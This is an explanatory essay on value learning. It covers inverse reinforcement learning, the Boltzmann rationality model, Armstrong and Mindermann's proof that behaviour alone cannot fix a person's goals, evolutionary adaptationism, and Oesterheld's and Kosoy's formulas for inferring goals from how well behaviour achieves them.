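# Can human values be recovered by treating humans as products of optimization?

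## What people pursue and what shaped them

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from evidence about them, so that a machine can act on those values. It is needed because writing down a person's goals by hand is hard. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where nobody has a ready-made scoring rule for either job. Many methods start from behaviour instead. They treat a person as pursuing their wants imperfectly, and infer those wants from what the person does.

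Some proposals also draw on the fact that humans evolved by natural selection, and describe people as "products of optimization". The phrase combines two claims. One is that a person optimizes, imperfectly, for their own goals. The other is that natural selection optimized people, imperfectly, for fitness, which is the expected genetic contribution to later generations, including through relatives. Either claim can be true without the other. A thermostat pursues a target temperature, though natural selection didn't shape it. A seedling bends towards light because selection favoured seedlings that did so, and we can explain this without supposing that the seedling has a goal. Both claims are partly true of humans, which makes it easy to jump from a fact about where a want came from to a conclusion about what the person wants.

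### Reading preferences off a drive to work

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) opens with the example of a driver's route from home to work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can drive to work two ways. The motorway takes 20 minutes and crosses a high bridge. The river road takes 25. Over 100 mornings she takes the river road 73 times. To get from those mornings to her preferences, an observer needs a planner, a model of how she turns goals into behaviour, including every bias and limit. If the observer assumes that she always takes the best route, the 27 motorway mornings make sense only if she finds the routes exactly equal, and then the lopsided count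 is a puzzle. So most work allows for error, usually through Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often and that their errors are random:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here, s is the state the person is in, such as being at the junction where the two routes part, and a is an action she can take there. P(a|s) is the probability that she takes that action. Q(s,a) is the total reward she can expect over the rest of the drive if she takes that action and then does as well as possible. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each exponential by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to one. β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she chooses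 the best option approaches one.

An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer preferences from counts. The ratio 73 to 27 is about 2.7, or e to the power 1, so β times the difference in Q between the routes must be about 1. If β is 1 and every five minutes of driving reduces reward by one unit, the river road comes out one unit ahead despite losing one unit for its longer drive. Something else about it must therefore be worth two units to her, or ten minutes of driving each morning. If the observer set β to 2, the same data would give seven and a half minutes. Neither figure explains why the road is worth the extra time to her. She may like the river or dislike the bridge. She may also have taken the river road for years without ever timing the motorway, in which case the observer has mistaken a habit for a preference.

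Real applications are similar but involve more roads. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average counts in the data, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions. The exponential form follows from that choice. On trips held out for testing, the model with learned preferences matched at least 90% of the route's distance in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that assumed drivers want the fastest route.

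Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the method to roads worldwide, training on 110 million trips. The fastest route exactly matched the one driven in 39% of trips, and the learned rewards raised that to 50%. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever shuts. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by attaching a large positive reward to the gated stretch. That reward improves route planning because it cancels the map's error, but it would be a mistake to infer that drivers value the gated stretch itself. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using a learned reward to imitate behaviour, where it hardly matters whether the reward matches anyone's intentions, and using it to learn what people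 want, where the match is essential. Value learning is the second use, so accurate route prediction is only indirect evidence that it has worked.

### What the noise term hides

Researchers also use this formula well outside driving. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies it to comparisons between options, to a person pushing a robot's arm away, and even to switching the robot off, treating each as a choice that carries information about reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs, uses the two-option form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes this formula as the standard model in RLHF, usually with one fixed β for every judgment.

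The formula is popular largely because it is convenient, and small decisions about how to apply it change the answer. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Applying the formula to whole paths gives each a third of the probability, but applying it at each junction gives the separate path half and the other two a quarter each. If a driver spread her trips evenly across the three paths, an observer using the junction version would conclude that she slightly disliked the separate one.

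The randomness also has another possible explanation. Rawat and Rust show that economists derived the same probabilities from models in which the person always picks the best option. The choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. On that reading, the commuter made no mistake on the 27 mornings she took the motorway. She had an early meeting, or the river road was flooded. The two accounts can fit the data equally well, but they differ on whether she left her usual route by mistake or for a reason.

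Systematic mistakes are a harder problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of high and low probabilities, all of which push choices in a particular direction. Lowering β makes the predicted choices more random but doesn't account for this bias. Horter and colleagues use the "Linda" question, in which most people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Under a Boltzmann model with any positive β, a consistent majority for the wrong answer implies a preference for it.

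A perfectly Boltzmann agent would also have to estimate the value of its options perfectly, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. It would know exactly how good each route is but act on that knowledge unreliably. Someone who has never timed the motorway is in nearly the opposite position, since they don't know how good that route is but may act reliably on their best guess. Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the observer already knows their reward, it will not recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

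### What selection explains

If people's behaviour isn't enough to determine their goals, human evolution might provide further evidence. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, offspring inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many descendants individuals or their relatives leave. The more successful variant then becomes more common. An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects raised fitness in the past, so it may do nothing for anyone's fitness today.

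A by-product is a trait that exists because it is tied to an adaptation, not because selection favoured its own effects. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, happens to be red. Biologists also call by-products spandrels, after a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* notes that people often see this paper as the origin of the modern dispute over how common by-products are.

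The ancestral environment of a trait is the range of past conditions under which selection favoured it. It is not a single place or period, and the ancestral environment of eyes is far older than that of speech. Mismatch occurs when an adaptation operates in conditions unlike its ancestral environment. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious. They still prefer cheeseburgers because taste buds evolved when calories were scarce.

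The example shows why the two claims about optimization must be kept separate. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call it a "seductive error" to believe that because evolution maximizes fitness, organisms are trying to maximize it. They were arguing against colleagues who explained behaviour by its contribution to present fitness, including Austin Hughes, who had called appeals to past advantage a very weak method. Tooby and Cosmides reply that a person's genes are fixed at conception, so a trait's present effects cannot have produced it, and behaviour suits present conditions only as far as they resemble past ones.

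That answer is persuasive as an account of causes, but Tooby and Cosmides themselves allow the rival approach as a rule of thumb. Treating an animal as a fitness-maximizer will often predict what it does if its surroundings have changed little. They also accept that some psychological mechanisms seek goals, meaning that they represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until it comes about. IRL is meant to infer those goals. A learner that instead used fitness as the commuter's reward function would have to score her two routes by how many descendants she could expect from each.

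### Three kinds of adaptationism

How much a value learner can get from evolutionary history depends on how much of human psychology selection explains. Biologists who put selection at the centre are called adaptationists, but the word covers several positions. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes these:

- **Empirical adaptationism** is a claim about the living world. Selection is powerful and everywhere, few constraints limit the variation it works on, and one can largely predict the outcome of evolution by attending to selection alone.
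- **Explanatory adaptationism** is a claim about which questions matter. The apparent design of organisms and their fit to their surroundings are the big questions in biology, and selection is the answer to them.
- **Methodological adaptationism** is advice to researchers. The best way to approach a biological system is to look for adaptation and good design.

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. If selection accounted for only 1% of genetic change at the molecular level, Dawkins could reply that this is the 1% that counts. George Williams may have favoured explanations by selection but rejected the methodological advice, since he held that adaptation is an "onerous" concept, to be used only where the evidence forces it.

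A learner that relies only on IRL does not need any of the three kinds of adaptationism to be true. One that infers present motives from ancestral problems needs empirical adaptationism to be true, at least for the traits it reasons about. Explanatory adaptationism is not enough, because selection could be the only source of good design and still have little influence on most of what people want. Methodological adaptationism is more useful because it suggests which hypotheses to try first, but most of those hypotheses could still be false. A learner that has to assign a probability to each candidate motive needs to know how often such hypotheses are true.

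A value learner could confine this requirement to motives. Godfrey-Smith allows that someone can hold any of the three views for only one class of traits, and many biologists who are strong adaptationists about bodies and behaviour make an exception for molecules. But he warns against picking promising traits, succeeding with them, and then generalizing to the rest. Success with hunger, for example, would give little reason to be confident about a taste for river views.

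Whether the restricted claim holds for human motives is an open question. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing empirical adaptationism one trait at a time, by comparing how well a model containing only selection predicts the trait with how well a model that adds other evolutionary factors does. If the first predicts about as well as the second, the trait supports adaptationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an extensive literature search found only four analyses with the elements this test requires, and none of them was about humans.

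Novick (2026), in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, argues that the three kinds of adaptationism are less separate than they look, because the arguments for the empirical and methodological kinds rely on the explanatory one. Part of the argument is that a selection-only model can explain why a trait beat the available variants, but not why other variants never arose. This gap is serious for a biologist but matters less to a value learner, which needs to know which motives people ended up with more than how they came to have them. A value learner would still need to know which motives were available to be selected, and fossils offer little evidence of that. The research it would draw on may also be poorly suited to its needs, since Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, places the adaptationism of evolutionary psychologists closest to the explanatory kind, which is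 the least useful to a value learner.

### From fitness to behaviour and back

The two claims describe successive steps. Differences in fitness among ancestors shaped people's motives. A motive here is a psychological state that moves a person towards an outcome, whatever the state's evolutionary history. Planning then turns motives into behaviour, aided by beliefs, habits and biases that have their own evolutionary histories. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an everyday example: evolution supplied the hunger, and the author worked out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

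An inference method observes only behaviour and has to work backwards from it, through planning, to motives. To use evolution as evidence, it must also connect those motives to the conditions that favoured them. Each step can go wrong. The commuter may take the river road because she wrongly believes it is faster, and her behaviour alone cannot show whether she is mistaken about the route or prefers it. Or she may be avoiding the bridge because of an unease that evolved when ancestors who kept back from steep drops left more descendants, and that she now feels even on a bridge with high barriers. A learner given this history might infer that her underlying goal is safety and send her over the bridge every morning, since the bridge is safe. She might be grateful or she might hate it. And if she takes the road because she enjoys the river, and that pleasure is a by-product of something selection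 favoured for other reasons, a learner that looked only for adaptations would discard the best part of her drive as noise.

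## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

The commuter's 100 mornings could not show whether she preferred the river road or was wrong about the motorway. Watching her on other roads and over more years would not settle it either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could not determine the person's goals from that knowledge alone.

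### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Their setting is a world with a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows which action. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. A state can include the person's whole history, so a policy can respond to the past. A reward function R gives every pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A person is then a pair (p, R), and a pair fits the observed behaviour if

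p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R. The theorem is that for any π and any R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The commuter's morning behaviour is therefore consistent with loving rivers, hating them, wanting to be late for work, or wanting nothing.

The same gap appears in a Bayesian calculation. To judge how well a candidate R explains the behaviour, the observer has to average over planners:

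P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the observer's prior probability for each one. Behaviour does not determine P(p). The Boltzmann model sets it by putting all the probability on one family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this need for an assumption as an instance of David Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a further premise.

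The paper describes its proof as trivial, and the planner in it is absurd as a model of human psychology. The important question is how much an observer must assume, beyond the behaviour itself, to rule such planners out.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

Regret is the usual measure of the harm a machine does by acting on the wrong reward function. It is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus what the machine's policy earned. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a lower bound on regret for robots with faulty reward signals. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

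The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M be the highest total reward any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and V the total the machine's policy earns. The machine's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best total is −m, the machine earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the result.

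This is a bound on the worst case. Machines guided by behaviour may do better on average, but the behaviour does not guarantee that they will.

### Cake or salad

Suppose a man always chooses cake at a canteen that offers cake and salad. At least three pairs of goals and decision procedures fit this behaviour.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Regret if a machine brings cake | Regret if it brings salad |
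|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants cake | Takes whatever he wants most | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| He wants salad but lacks self-control | Takes whatever is sweetest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He acts on reflex | Takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a machine tosses a coin to decide whether to bring him cake or salad, its expected regret is one half whichever he wants. The maximum regret is 1, and the bound of Everitt and colleagues is half the maximum, so no other rule has a better worst case.

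More evidence about his behaviour does not rule out the reading on which he wants cake. Suppose he buys salad every Sunday and throws it away on Friday, tells his friends that he ought to eat better, and once asked the canteen to stop selling cake. Most people would now decide that he wants the salad, or wants to be someone who eats it. But buying, talking and asking are also actions, so they belong to π, and he could want cake and still do all three because he likes owning salad and likes his friends to think him sensible. This explanation is laboured, which makes it tempting to reject.

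### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many impossibility results in machine learning are harmless because a preference for simple explanations gets round them. Any run of data has endless possible continuations, and a learner that bets on the simplest usually does well. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same remedy works here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, and built three degenerate pairs, each of which is little more than a copy of π:

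- (p_π, 0) combines the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and runs on rails.
- (p_g, R_π) combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person did and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wanted every single thing they did, including dialling the wrong number.
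- (−p_g, −R_π) flips both signs. The reward is −1 for what the person did and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The person hates everything they do and never fails to do it.

All three degenerate pairs output π, and they are also short to write down. In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, is a single loop in most programming languages. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant c, so no pair that fits, including the true one, can be shorter than a degenerate pair by more than c.

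Sign-flipping is a problem even for a learner that has excluded all three. If (p, R) is the right account of a person, then (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour and is about equally simple, since code that minimizes a cost is no longer than code that maximizes a reward. But a machine that mistook a person's costs for rewards would keep bringing the cake-lover salad.

In principle, this result depends a lot on the language in which the programs are written. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In one possible language, the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, which makes the result false. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the steps above add no more than c, for a c that seems intuitively small, and they acknowledge that defining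 a "reasonable" language is a long-standing open problem. A language rigged like the one above is not much help to a value learner, because its designer would already need a view about which parts of a person are wants and which are mistakes.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the degenerate pairs still rank as simple. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows hybrids that treat the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

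The paper goes further and conjectures that the pair people would judge reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair, it argues, has to record the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the pair would have to include the reason this seems to work better for chocolate than for wine. It would also reflect contestable choices about what counts as rational, for which thousands of years of searching have not produced a simple recipe.

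These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce π, because π is complicated too. If brains compute actions from wants, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may include a description of those wants, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from π, would then be slightly longer. Physics has its own degenerate pairs, such as starting conditions that list every event in history together with laws that do nothing, and few physicists have given up on simplicity because of them. So the conjecture may be false. Even then, the true pair would be only slightly simpler than the degenerate ones, and its sign-flipped version would still be about as simple as the true pair.

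### Ambiguities that more watching can reduce

IRL researchers had long known that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, even for a perfectly rational agent. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each changes neither the agent's choices nor the order of its preferences.

Reward shaping is more awkward. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

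r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h there, and γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. This is like giving the commuter a credit when she reaches the river and taking it back when she leaves. Her best route stays the same, so we cannot tell from her driving whether the credit exists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that in a single environment, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a term of this kind, however rich the data. Rawat and Rust point to an extreme case, which closely resembles the reward for doing exactly what was done. Setting the reward for each action to log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the agent takes it in state s, reproduces any Boltzmann behaviour perfectly.

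Watching the agent in an environment with different rules reduces this ambiguity, because shaping terms cancel only under the original rules for moving between states. If the roads change, two reward functions that predicted the same route before can predict different ones. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different rules are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

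That proof is for a known planner. If the planner is also unknown, a new environment only adds states to π, and the indifferent planner accounts for them as easily as the old ones. Even if the man takes cake in a thousand canteens, the three readings in the table will fit as well as before.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner. These assumptions cannot be deduced from observations, and they let the learner choose between reward-planner pairs that fit the behaviour equally well. Boltzmann rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests weaker ones, such as "people are at least weakly rational", or a label marking a particular case of anchoring as a bias.

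Such an assumption is normative because it determines which parts of a person a machine should serve and which it should correct or work around. It also separates informing people from manipulating them. Sales can rise after either an honest or a manipulative advertisement, and a naive learner would infer in both cases that the buyers like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann would count a machine as overriding someone's preferences when it steers them into situations where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. Applying that test requires a reward function to compare the behaviour with.

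People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that these assumptions serve a different purpose from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a thing as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Someone who assigns preferences to a person in order to satisfy them needs more than good predictions, because all the pairs that fit π predict equally well.

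### Judgements people share

If humans already hold the missing assumptions, perhaps a machine can learn them from us. In Armstrong's hopeful scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences give the machine a rough idea of each category. It can then interpret psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia, and use them to refine the categories. Without the labels, the text is just more behaviour, so the machine could predict that a politician would give a certain speech but have no basis for deciding whether to believe it.

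In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases do not form two natural groups. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. Moral feelings about purity use some of the same mental processes as disgust. A machine trained on a few labels might then sort familiar cases correctly but go badly wrong on new ones, and more intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves would be unclear.

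People also don't always agree about why someone acted or what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A machine that copied human judgement would have to choose whose judgement to copy, and from what point in time.

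Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's preferences should be the same in both, so bias probably explains any differences. This comparison is useful for finding cases worth asking about, but it does not show which side is biased. Someone who eats cake but praises salad may lack self-control, or may be saying what he thinks others want to hear. Martin accepts that the machine would still need some labels, though perhaps fewer.

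### Looking inside the head

Another reply is that a person is more than a policy. Two people can behave identically while their brains do different things, and an observer who can look inside has evidence that the policy π leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win his money, or perhaps because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are opposites, yet both lead her to call.

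We could tell whether she wants the money or Bob by examining her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half, she seems to be pursuing Bob.

This escapes the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But the inference relies on the labels in the code, so it works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Neurons have no labels, so someone who found a circuit in the cake-eater that becomes active at the sight of icing would still have to decide whether it was a desire or the trigger for a reflex. Brain data narrow the options a great deal once an observer has a theory of what a desire looks like in a brain, but that theory is again partly a normative assumption.

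### Sets of feasible rewards

Later technical work mostly accepts the impossibility result and looks for the smallest addition that would make goals recoverable from behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. With enough data, the method is provably as good as any could be, if people behave the same way in training and in use. For the cake-eater, this means assuming that he fails at lunch in the same way as he fails at tasks where somebody has told him the goal.

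In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then consider every reward function under which the demonstrator stays within that limit, called the feasible reward set, rather than picking a single reward function at the start. With several demonstrators, they keep only the reward functions feasible for all of them, so the set can only shrink as data come in.

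In the canteen example, let cake be worth x and salad 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. A man who always takes cake falls short of the best choice by 1 − 2x if x is below 0.5, and by nothing otherwise. If the observer allows no shortfall (ε = 0), x must be at least 0.5. If ε = 0.2, x must be at least 0.4. His choices are consistent with wanting only salad (x = 0) only if ε = 1, which allows the largest possible mistake.

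The method can learn from people who are all far from optimal. Kim and colleagues simulated travellers on a grid with 20 portals, where each traveller knew how to use only one. They then measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, where zero would be perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, the method used on the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, it only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the average of the travellers' behaviour and so learned their mistakes.

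But the limit ε is an assumption about the planner, and the guarantees hold only if it does not exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it while monitoring performance on held-out tests, which requires some other way to recognize good performance. Even with the right limit, the feasible set always includes a reward function that assigns every action the same value, much like the interpretation that the man wants nothing. To avoid selecting this function, they choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume is worse.

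The simulated travellers also shared one true reward and made different mistakes, so each could expose what the others had missed. But people often make the same mistakes. If everyone in a canteen takes cake out of the same weakness, observing more diners will not reveal that weakness.

Evolutionary history might explain weaknesses common to a whole species, and it is evidence from outside anyone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider using it to treat biases as rational in ancestral conditions, but reject this because it assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. There may be other ways to use it. An evolved taste for sugar could be the origin of what the man wants, or of what keeps him from the salad. Can knowledge of how people evolved supply the missing assumption, or does reading a person's goals from their history require another assumption?

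## Inferring goals from how well something achieves an outcome

Much of the evidence that hearts are for pumping blood is how well they pump it. One-way valves and chambers that squeeze in sequence would be a remarkable coincidence in an organ that did some other job. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires a further assumption, and the same reasoning might supply it. If a person's actions are unusually well suited to some outcome, perhaps the person wants that outcome. Caspar Oesterheld and Vanessa Kosoy have each turned this idea into a formula that ranks possible goals.

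### A goal as a chooser's purpose

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to define what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences in a world where nobody has listed the agents in advance. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next. The grid contains only patterns of cells, which he calls structures. For any structure, he wants to know its utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

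If we met a very odd organism, he suggests, we might put it in different environments and see what it does to them. A quantity that rises wherever the organism goes may be something it wants. But entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, would rise just as surely without the organism, so we wouldn't conclude from its rise that the organism wants disorder.

Oesterheld captures this by treating u as a hypothesis and the structure as the data. He admits that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" for the hypothesis to be about, and gets round the problem by equating two statements:

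- u is the goal of the structure.
- Maximizing u was the goal of an entity that chose the structure.

The entity is imaginary, but the second statement describes a process that could have produced the data, which is what a statistical model needs. We can write the probability that the entity had goal u and chose this structure in two ways:

P(u|structure) P(structure) = P(structure|u) P(u)

P(structure) is the same whichever goal we are considering, so it drops out when we compare goals:

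P(u|structure) ∝ P(structure|u) P(u)

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal u. Oesterheld suggests that it should be higher for goals with shorter descriptions. P(structure|u) is the probability that a roughly rational entity trying to maximize u would choose this structure over all others that could fill the same cells.

That last term counts against entropy as the goal, because the probabilities of all the structures must add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the entity has 1,000 structures to choose from. If it wants entropy, they all do equally well, and it picks ours with probability 1/1,000. If it wants copies of a certain pattern, and only ours and one other structure make them, the probability is 1/2. With equal priors, copying the pattern is 500 times as likely to be the goal as raising entropy.

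Oesterheld says that the priors are ultimately subjective, and that rational choice is hard to formalize and disputed among decision theorists. For value learning, a bigger problem is that the method equates an entity's goals with the purpose of someone who would choose it. Breeders selected dairy cows for milk over many generations, but a cow seeks grass, rest and her calf. The method would still make milk a strong candidate for her goal, because an entity that wanted milk would be very likely to choose her and "produce milk" is a short description.

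If we replace the breeders with natural selection and milk with descendants, the same argument applies to people. Selection isn't an entity with a purpose, but the formula needs only an imaginary one. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish what a person is trying to achieve from what selection shaped the person to achieve. Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, rather than choosing a single one. A machine that followed this definition would give some weight to the cow's grazing and some to her milk yield.

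### Kosoy's score

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, starts from an agent's policy. In a compact form, her proposal is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U]

U is a utility function, and K(U) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the numerator. The denominator measures how easy the agent's achievement is. It equals 1 if every policy would do at least as well as the agent, and is tiny if hardly any would. A policy does at least as well if it gets at least as much expected utility across the environments the agent might be in.

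Kosoy draws the "random" policy from a Solomonoff prior, which favours policies with short programs rather than giving every policy an equal chance. If the shortest program for a policy is k bits long, the policy has a probability of roughly 2^(−k). A simple policy such as "always turn left" is therefore more likely to be drawn than one that needs a long program.

The compact formula is a paraphrase. Kosoy's own text, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives several versions of a measure of how agent-like a policy is. One of them is the highest value, over all U and M, of

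log(1 / Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U]) − K(U, M)

M is in effect a programming language, and choosing it fixes the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. With M fixed, this expression is the logarithm of the compact formula. Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent. She considers any utility function at or near the top score a candidate for the agent's own, but doesn't treat the scores as probabilities.

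Oesterheld's and Kosoy's formulas are closely related. Suppose Oesterheld's imaginary entity picks at random from the structures that do at least as well on u as the one we are studying. The chance that it picks ours is our structure's baseline probability divided by the total probability of all the structures that do at least as well. The baseline probability is the same for every u, so it cancels when we compare different u. Using 2^(−K(u)) as the prior then gives Kosoy's formula. The match isn't exact, because the threshold depends on the structure and so these chances don't add up to one over all structures, but the correction is small when the denominators are as tiny as one in a billion.

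### Why a contrived goal scores badly

An obvious objection is that this method will overfit. Any behaviour is perfect under a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pair with the greedy planner. If almost no random policy would match the behaviour exactly, the denominator is tiny, and the contrived goal seems certain to score highest.

Kosoy replies that such a function is too complicated. It has to contain a copy of the whole policy π, so K(U) is about K(π). A random draw from the prior also produces π itself with a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), so the denominator can't be much smaller than that. The score of the contrived goal is therefore at most about

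2^(−K(π)) / 2^(−K(π)) = 1

A goal can score far higher than 1 if describing it takes far fewer bits than describing any policy that achieves it equally well. Winning at chess seems to be such a goal, since the rules fit on a page and very few random programs would play as well as a grandmaster.

But a short program containing only the rules and a little more code would beat her easily, by searching every line of play to the end. If the goal takes 400 bits to describe and the search program takes 450, its prior probability is about 2^(−450), so the grandmaster's score for chess can't exceed 2^50 however well she plays. The same limit applies to every other goal that exhaustive search would achieve better than she does. The scores for her real goals would therefore bunch together below that limit.

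The search would take far too long, so a fairer comparison would also penalize programs for their running time. Kosoy expects to replace the Solomonoff prior and Kolmogorov complexity with "frugal" versions that allow for limited computing power. Finding a suitable frugal prior is an open problem in her agenda.

### Goals that people fail to achieve

The formula also keeps the other two degenerate pairs from scoring above 1, because the denominator is 1 for both. If a person's reward is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well. If the rewards are the reverse of what the person pursues, the person does as badly as possible, so every random policy does at least as well. Simplicity alone could not rule out this sign-flipped account.

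In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy presents her approach as a disagreement with Armstrong and Mindermann, whom she reads as arguing that nobody can assign a utility function from behaviour alone. But their theorem still holds. Her formula has no separate term for the planner because it already assumes that people are good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

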